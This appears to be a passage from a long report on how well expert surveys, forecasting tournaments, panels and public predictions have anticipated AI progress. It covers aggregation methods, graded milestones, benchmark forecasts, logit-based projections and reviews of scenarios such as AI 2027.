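The headline question asks about high-level machine intelligence. Machines reach it when, unaided, they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain how they turn the answers into a forecast:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and supply the years. The other half receive the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supply the probabilities.
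2. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, and each curve climbs from 0% towards 100% as time passes.
3. They average the curves year by year. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability by year *t*, the group's probability is *F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*).
4. The headline date is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%.

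The choice of curve matters most for people who think the event is far off. Suppose someone gives it a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 50. A gamma curve can match all three answers to within one percentage point, and a lognormal curve, another common choice, matches them about as well. The gamma curve reaches 50% after about 120 years and the lognormal after about 138, though the respondent gave neither date.

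The way a survey averages answers also affects the result. Suppose three people's curves reach 50% after 10, 20 and 100 years, each assuming a constant chance per year. The average curve crosses 50% after about 23 years, while the middle person's date is 20 years away and the mean of the three dates is 43. The survey's "median" is the date when the average curve crosses 50%, though people often quote it as the middle researcher's answer.

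*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) stresses that both steps require judgement. Its reanalysis gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which conveys the uncertainty much better than a single year. Individual researchers' forecasts vary even more. According to *2022 ai expert survey results*, a post announcing that round, nearly every combination of date and probability had someone who more or less endorsed it.

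### The same event, decades apart

The survey also asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

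An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should beat them at every job. Yet the forecast date for occupations has always been at least 56 years later than the date for tasks. The organisers assign the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents don't differ systematically. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations also comes after several others about particular jobs, including one that asks for a job likely to be among the last to go. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate may well name a later date for all jobs.

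Researchers' forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. In 2023, answers from those asked for years put a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks 17 years away, while answers from those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues found the same bias in every round. They also used a less direct method, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years.

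Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, the first since the launch of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. That shift is smaller than the 17-year difference between the two ways of asking the question, but it is still real because the wording stayed the same between surveys. New respondents don't explain it either, since researchers from the four added venues held similar views to the rest.

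Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less, by one year on average, but most of those tasks were only about five years off to begin with. If a task's expected date moved from 2027 to 2026, the remaining wait fell from five years in the first survey to three in the second, or by 40%. The wait for human-level machines fell from 37 years to 24, or by 35%. Researchers seem to have shortened all their forecasts by roughly the same proportion.

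The direction of change is informative, but respondents hold the dates loosely. Someone with a worked-out model of AI progress wouldn't double the expected wait because a form asked for a probability. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many respondents had probably never considered the question in these terms. They were experts in fields such as computer vision and had to produce an opinion on the spot.

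### How the milestones turned out

The survey's forecasts for specific tasks are easier to grade than its forecasts for human-level AI. In the table below, the medians for 2016 and 2022 and the outcomes up to 2023 come from Alexander. Those outcomes are partly a matter of judgement.

| Task | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
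| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain a game-playing program's moves | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
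| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after about 50,000 training games | 2024–25 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |
| Solve a famous open mathematical problem | – | about 2054 (December 2024 round) | 2026 |

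The survey's Go question concerned how efficiently a program can learn, since it allowed the program only as many training games as a top professional has played. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, but it had trained on far more games than a person could play in a lifetime, so its victory doesn't settle the question.

The date a task was achieved is also only the latest date it could have become feasible. The survey counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could accomplish it within a year if it chose to, so a famous problem solved in September 2026 may have been feasible as early as September 2025.

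### Alexander's two verdicts

When Alexander checked the 2016 forecasts in 2023, they looked very accurate. By his count, six milestones had come later than the median forecast and six earlier, while the median for the history essay was exactly right. Only one outcome fell outside the experts' 90% range. AI had not yet mastered Angry Birds, though they had been 90% sure it would have by then.

Nine milestones had arrived earlier than the median 2022 forecast and none later. For eight of the nine, the experts had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon. Some had already been met before the survey. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet three years later the median respondent expected that in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, for which respondents had predicted waits of four to ten years, so confusion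 over being asked about solved problems could explain only some of the errors.

Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's Law, a joke that human-level AI is always about thirty years away. Perhaps respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the current year. A "medium-hard" task then gets five to ten years in both 2016 and 2022. If AI masters the task in 2023, the 2016 forecast looks accurate and the 2022 forecast looks too late, although both groups reasoned in the same way.

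The data partly support this. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved six years if respondents had kept forecasting the same number of years ahead, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. The medians are also suspiciously round. In 2016, 15 of the 32 fell exactly ten years ahead, and in 2022, 16 fell exactly five years ahead.

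Both verdicts were somewhat too strong. The perfect score on the essay depends on which answers one uses, since the organisers' 2016 figure, which combined both ways of asking the question, was 2026. Alexander also marks two tasks, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as done in the first table but not done in the second.

Right-censoring also affects the second verdict. Every median from the 2022 round was 2024 or later, so a grader in 2023 could identify forecasts that were too slow but none that were too fast. Even so, the respondents' 10% dates were too late overall. If those dates had been sound, about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived by then, but eight did.

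### Famous mathematical problems in 2026

The largest errors concern mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median forecast in the December 2024 round for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. That forecast was thirty years out, consistent with Platt's Law, but the achievement took less than two years.

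| Problem | Announced in 2026 | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős unit distance conjecture | May, by OpenAI | Resolved |
| Navier–Stokes problem (Millennium) | 8 September, by OpenAI | Proved and checked by computer; no prize awarded |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 6 October, by OpenAI | Proved |
| Riemann hypothesis (Millennium) | 20 November, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude | Proved and checked by computer; prize undecided |

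The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth flow can ever break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, with the speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The solution is a shrinking vortex, and a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the Clay Institute's formulation allows. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and solved it in 88 hours. They spent another 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem.

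A month after the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, members of the Lean community confirmed that the proof was valid and that its formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Nobody, including Alpöge, understands the whole argument yet. Mathematicians are still reading a separate 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

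The Clay Institute awards a Millennium Prize only after a proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC these rules date from before AI. OpenAI has said it won't seek the Navier–Stokes prize. A forecast that AI would not win a Millennium Prize in 2026 is therefore holding up well, although a forecast that it would not solve a Millennium problem has failed.

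Navier–Stokes is a clearer example of the survey's milestone than the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof, at least early on, and a strict grader could call that a joint achievement. The survey's respondents weren't the only people surprised. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

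### What a median says about a limit

The 2054 median leaves a 50% chance that AI solves such a problem earlier. Todd describes it as an estimate that AI "wouldn't" do so until then, which makes it sound like a limit forecast. If the chance were constant over time, the median would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. That is still a bad forecast, with a Brier score of about 0.92, but it didn't rule out a solution by that date. Respondents in the 2023 round likewise gave human-level machines a 10% chance by 2027, twenty years before the headline date.

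Readers also can't tell from a survey's median forecast why respondents expect a long delay. A researcher may predict that AI will take thirty years to learn a task because it lacks a specific ability, or may give thirty years as a default answer for very hard tasks. Both answers look the same in the data. Treating the median as evidence of a bottleneck therefore means assuming that respondents had a particular obstacle in mind and were right about it.

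The order in which AI achieved the tasks suggests that many respondents had no such insight. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks that the 2022 respondents expected soonest and the ones AI actually achieved first. They expected Angry Birds to be the first task on the list that AI achieved, but AI still had not achieved it when ChatGPT was writing essays. Forecasts for mathematics did get closer between 2016 and 2022, when respondents moved the date for publishable theorems 29 years earlier, but the new date was still at least eleven years too late.

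Surveys are better evidence of what researchers think than of what AI will be able to do. The answers vary so widely that they can refute a claim that experts agree AI will never do something, or that everyone in the field expects it soon. If the questions are worded the same way each time, surveys can also show that researchers as a group have changed their minds. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that need more careful study.

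## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write questions that will have definite answers, collect probabilities and score them later, often with prize money at stake. This gives forecasters a reason to be careful, whereas researchers lose nothing by answering a survey carelessly. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a large tournament on world events from 2011 to 2015. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the tournament showed that careful scorekeeping can identify people and methods that substantially outperform baselines. People with a proven record of this kind, usually on world events, are called superforecasters. Since 2021, several organisers have tested how well superforecasters and other forecasters can predict developments in AI.

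### A 2025 forecast that came true in 2022

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched one of the earliest contests in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, estimated the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question carried a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt (2022) compared the first set of forecasts with the results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

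| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (high-school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to professional level) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt thought was aggressive. Google's Minerva model passed 50% in 2022.

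MATH's creators had made something close to a limit forecast themselves. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI progress, quotes their remark that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, so substantial progress would take "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". Minerva's developers changed the method by giving the model extra training on mathematical text, having it write out its steps, and taking a majority vote over many attempts. The remark about scale alone therefore holds up fairly well, but anyone who took it to mean that progress would be slow was wrong, because the new methods arrived within a year and a half.

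The size of the miss was also partly due to luck. Google released Minerva's result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have been slightly too high. Graders can reduce the effect of such timing by checking a forecast at several dates. In this case, the forecast would also have been too low at later dates, because the record kept rising.

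Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made some forecasts look more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought this might explain his miss on MMLU. On MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would have beaten his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt paid the forecasting group Samotsvety around $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% in 2026.

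In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that MATH reached 69.6% and MMLU 86.4%. These results were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so neither surprised him much. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again, although they had an extra month and he had publicly called their number too low. Steinhardt had also predicted where the gains would come from, and he identified most of the sources but forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data too.

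Two benchmarks are a small sample, and Steinhardt graded his own forecasts. Still, people could correct the 2021 error after seeing it once.

GPT-4 with a tool for running code scored 84.3% on MATH soon afterwards, and his readers disagreed about whether that counted as the record. One reader cited a ruling from early 2022 that excluded calculators and scripts, while another found nothing in the Metaculus question that ruled them out. The question's text didn't specify whether such tools were allowed, which made a difference of nearly 15 percentage points to the record.

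### Superforecasters, experts and two simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

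The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

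On average, the experts assigned these four outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters assigned them 9.7%. All four resulted from the same wave of better language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

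This makes it hard to blame the failed AI forecasts on general skepticism about new technology. It also means that a forecaster's caution can look wise in one field and mistaken in another.

Individual forecasters in both groups beat a sample of the educated public by a wide margin, but they did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. "No change" was wrong on all four AI outcomes above, so its good overall record came from other questions.

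The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", but it did no better than extending the trend line. A single superforecaster's prediction about AI is therefore a weaker source than the group median.

Discussion between the experts and superforecasters may also have made some forecasts worse. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million. The blog Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate in 2023 and expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. According to a reader of the blog who checked the tournament's full report, the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking with the superforecasters, who raised theirs only a little.

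Participants' scores on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views deserve trust, but so far a good three-year record is not a reason to prefer someone's long-term views.

### Benchmarks and other measures of progress

Most of the misses so far concern benchmarks, but a tournament on Metaculus also covered other measures. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament's 111 questions in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked the forecasts for these 69 for bias by recording the percentile of the forecast at which each true value fell. These percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 if forecasters are unbiased, and bunch towards the top if they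 expect too little progress.

Prieto found no bias across the questions as a whole, but the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies, though that result could be due to chance.

Prieto warns against concluding that AI does surprisingly well on tests and disappoints everywhere else, because some of the other measures have little to do with AI progress. One was the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the leading machines lacked the graphics chips that AI training relies on. Another was the number of papers posted in six months, which depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or very soon after ChatGPT's release.

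The tournament's forecasts were poor overall, averaging 0.70 on Metaculus's version of the log score, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's numerical questions. Higher scores are better, and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range would score zero. When forecasters were too optimistic, their errors were often large, with the true value more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th.

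A survey for 2025 had better results. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents were fairly junior and unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to beat people at every task by 2030. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 as the survey began, which raised several of the starting scores.

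| Benchmark | Start (after o3) | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

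Two forecasts were almost exactly right. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but later raised the result from 66.3%, which doubled the forecast's error to almost 13 points. On Cybench, many respondents assumed companies would hesitate to publish high scores that might alarm people.

SWE-bench Verified is the exception, because forecasters expected a higher score than models achieved. They reasoned that companies train hard for this test and that scores usually climb quickly once they are above the lowest levels. Epoch AI finds both arguments sound and is puzzled by the outcome. Between 5% and 10% of the questions seem faulty, too few to explain a score as low as 81%. Only 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had run.

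The respondents did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was closer to $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error, because even the bolder respondents, who might have tripled the correct figure, would have forecast $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

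Respondents also answered four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in a given area. OpenAI raised its ratings for cybersecurity, for chemical and biological weapons, and for autonomy. The median respondent had given these increases probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category.

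The revenue result weakens the idea that AI improves on tests without becoming more useful, because people were paying for it at nearly double the expected rate. But a benchmark measures something narrower than a job. RE-Bench problems have quick, clear feedback and few parallel tasks, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A score above 1 means that the AI beat the human experts' reference result, not that it can take over the research.

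### Why percentages mislead

On a steady growth curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is about the same size as one from 10% to 20%, notes Todd, who has scored his own forecasts. Forecasters often expect the same number of points each year instead, so if a model goes from 2% to 4% in one year, they expect another two points the next. Todd gives this as one reason his forecasts were too low.

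The logit puts scores on a scale where such steps are comparable. For a score *s*, written as a fraction,

logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. The scale is symmetrical around 50%, so going from 96% to 98% also adds 0.71.

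Test scores should rise more steadily as logits than as percentages. Suppose all the questions on a test are equally hard, and the chance of solving one follows an S-shaped logistic curve as a model's ability grows. If ability increases by the same amount each year, so does the logit, while the percentage rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so this is only an approximation.

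FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale matters. To project 2025's progress forward by a year:

1. Convert the scores. The logit of 2% is −3.89 and the logit of 40.7% is −0.38.
2. Subtract to find the year's gain, which is about 3.5.
3. Add the same gain again. The result is 3.14.
4. Convert back with *s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.14)), which gives 96%.

Adding percentage points would have given 79%, but Todd reports that AI reached about 94% by September 2026. In August 2025 he had forecast 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most.

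The calculation looks less impressive with a different starting point. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and its 24% was already known when 2025 began.

| Score taken as the start of 2025 | Logit gain during 2025 | Projection for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 3.5 | 96% |
| 24%, after o3 | 0.8 | 60% |

The two starting points are only weeks apart, but their projections differ by 36 points. Strictly, progress during 2025 began from 24%, so starting there is the more careful choice, but it gives the worse forecast. Starting from 2% worked better because it included the jump from o3, and progress happened to be very fast again in 2026.

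Projecting a benchmark score by repeating its previous gain in logits can fail, as it did for MATH. The MATH score rose from 6.9% to 50.3% by June 2022, a gain of 2.6 logits. Repeating that gain would have put the score at 93% a year later, but it reached only 69.6%. A projection from one interval is accurate only if the gain in that interval was typical. Forecasters who use this method should project from several starting dates and publish the range before the outcome is known.

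The scores also have to come from the same test. FrontierMath has several tiers of difficulty, and a score on the easier tiers can't be subtracted from a score on the hardest. Todd gives a score of 40% for the end of 2025, which agrees with Epoch AI's 40.7%, but comparing it with 94% is valid only if the 94% covers the same tiers under similar conditions. Faulty questions also limit scores. If a tenth of a test's official answers are wrong, no model can legitimately score much above 90%, and a logit projection that approaches 100% will overshoot.

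### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts from universities, companies and policy groups, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and published a comparison of forecasts with results in October 2026.

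| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% from Todd, well above the average panellist | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours from most panellists | Passed in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% from most panellists | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

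Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Two of his own forecasts were also far too low, and three were within his stated range. He says he had set his numbers about halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued.

Like Alexander's count in 2023, this one was made too early to include most overestimates. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be one. The early timing can't account for the large misses on programming and FrontierMath, where systems passed forecasts for the end of 2026 a year early. But the final share of forecasts that were too slow will probably be smaller than it looked in October.

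The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and gave the panel a starting time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. METR published a result close to that forecast on 8 May, before the survey had closed, measuring 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Even Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that by early March her January forecast for the 50% time horizon already looked clearly too conservative.

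Some panel forecasts with distant deadlines may score well even though their timing was badly off. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If OpenAI's computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem counts, that forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16. The score depends only on whether the event happens by the deadline, so experts who expected it in 2039 are not penalised for their timing.

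Todd is one panellist choosing which questions to discuss, so his comparison can't replace a full scoring of the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it looks forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters. Panellists in its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* disagreed enough to make this worthwhile. The median forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro were low, but the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts expected at least 60% by 2030.

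### The disputed 23%

LEAP's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked expert panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for reality. In the rapid scenario, AI would outdo any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The average answer for that scenario was 23%. LEAP's most quotable early finding was stated as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, which the panellists hadn't been asked to estimate.

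The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the answers can't be read as probabilities. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the squared error, so the first expert's best answer is 36%, but it would be 20% if the penalty were based on the absolute error.

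Few people will have worked this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures. The Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

It also defended the design on the grounds that people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while a question about the panel's vote will still have a definite answer. Ezra Karger of the Institute added that asking about other people's answers helps separate a stubborn expert's personal view from that of the group. Both are fair reasons to include such a question, but it doesn't replace asking experts what they believe, and titotal recommends asking both. titotal also accepts Karger's point that the report's main findings rest on much more than this one question out of 18.

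Another critic objected to the scenarios because even the slow one included robots that could load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until 2032. The comparison is loose, because the robots in the slow scenario needed a consistent environment and occasional human guidance. But panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option to choose, and the word "slow" may have affected what people considered normal.

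In 2026 Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that another of the panel's summaries, a short post about AI's own forecasting ability, left out much of the full report.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes AI progress in detail up to the end of 2027, by which time AI has automated its own development and far surpassed people. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They used a pace-of-progress multiplier, which is 1 if events keep up with the scenario and 0.5 if they move half as fast.

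They put the overall figure at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Preliminary analysis of further data in July 2026 raised it to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70–90%. Dividing the predicted wait by this figure gives the adjusted wait. In the scenario, AI automates all coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 32 months and happen in late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted date is mid-2028.

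Progress varied a good deal between metrics, which the multiplier does not show. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion. METR's time horizon grew at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the trajectory the forecasters published, which contained an error, and at 104% when measured against the trajectory their model implied.

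The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave 58–66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, they argue for the lower figures, which are less flattering to them. They have also published every prediction and verdict for others to check.

If AI progresses at 75% of the pace a forecast predicted, the forecast is still wrong, but by less than many forecasts that were too cautious. Todd, for instance, predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, more than four years after his forecast. AI reached 94% in about thirteen months, roughly four times the pace he expected.

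Company leaders made the same kind of error as *AI 2027*. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that people should have expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen. That is generous, because a promise that takes eighteen months instead of six has missed its deadline badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately picks the predictions that get the most attention, so its 20% success rate can't be compared directly with the panels' results.

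## Public predictions and bets by named people

A named person who makes a public prediction usually gives reasons, and critics usually respond to them. A panel's median forecast comes without reasons or responses, so individual cases show more clearly what each side thought a success or failure would prove. Because the cases here are famous, they can't be used to estimate how often such people are right. Two equally well-known cases belong with other evidence. Yann LeCun's argument that a language model's errors must accumulate depends on theory, and Rodney Brooks's predictions with specific dates for robots and self-driving cars depend on experience with deployed systems.

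### Trophies, cookies and grape juice

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Marcus (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-2 by typing the start of a passage and reading the model's continuation. He praised its fluency but showed that it kept track of things badly. When a passage described two trophies and then one more, the model's total was five. For four plates with one cookie each, its total was 24 cookies. It correctly completed that a person from Athens speaks Greek and one from Shanghai speaks Mandarin, but it also wrote that a person from Hamburg speaks fluent English and one from Mykonos speaks Creole.

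His examples strongly support his modest conclusion that GPT-2 could not reliably track who did what, where and why. He also concluded, more ambitiously, that learning from text alone had failed despite every advantage that money and computing could provide, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. This second conclusion assumes that a larger model of the same design would have the same fault.

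GPT-3 arrived a few months later with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote new questions for it, and their magazine article *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) made some of them famous. One described somebody with a bad cold who poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, couldn't smell anything wrong, and drank it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

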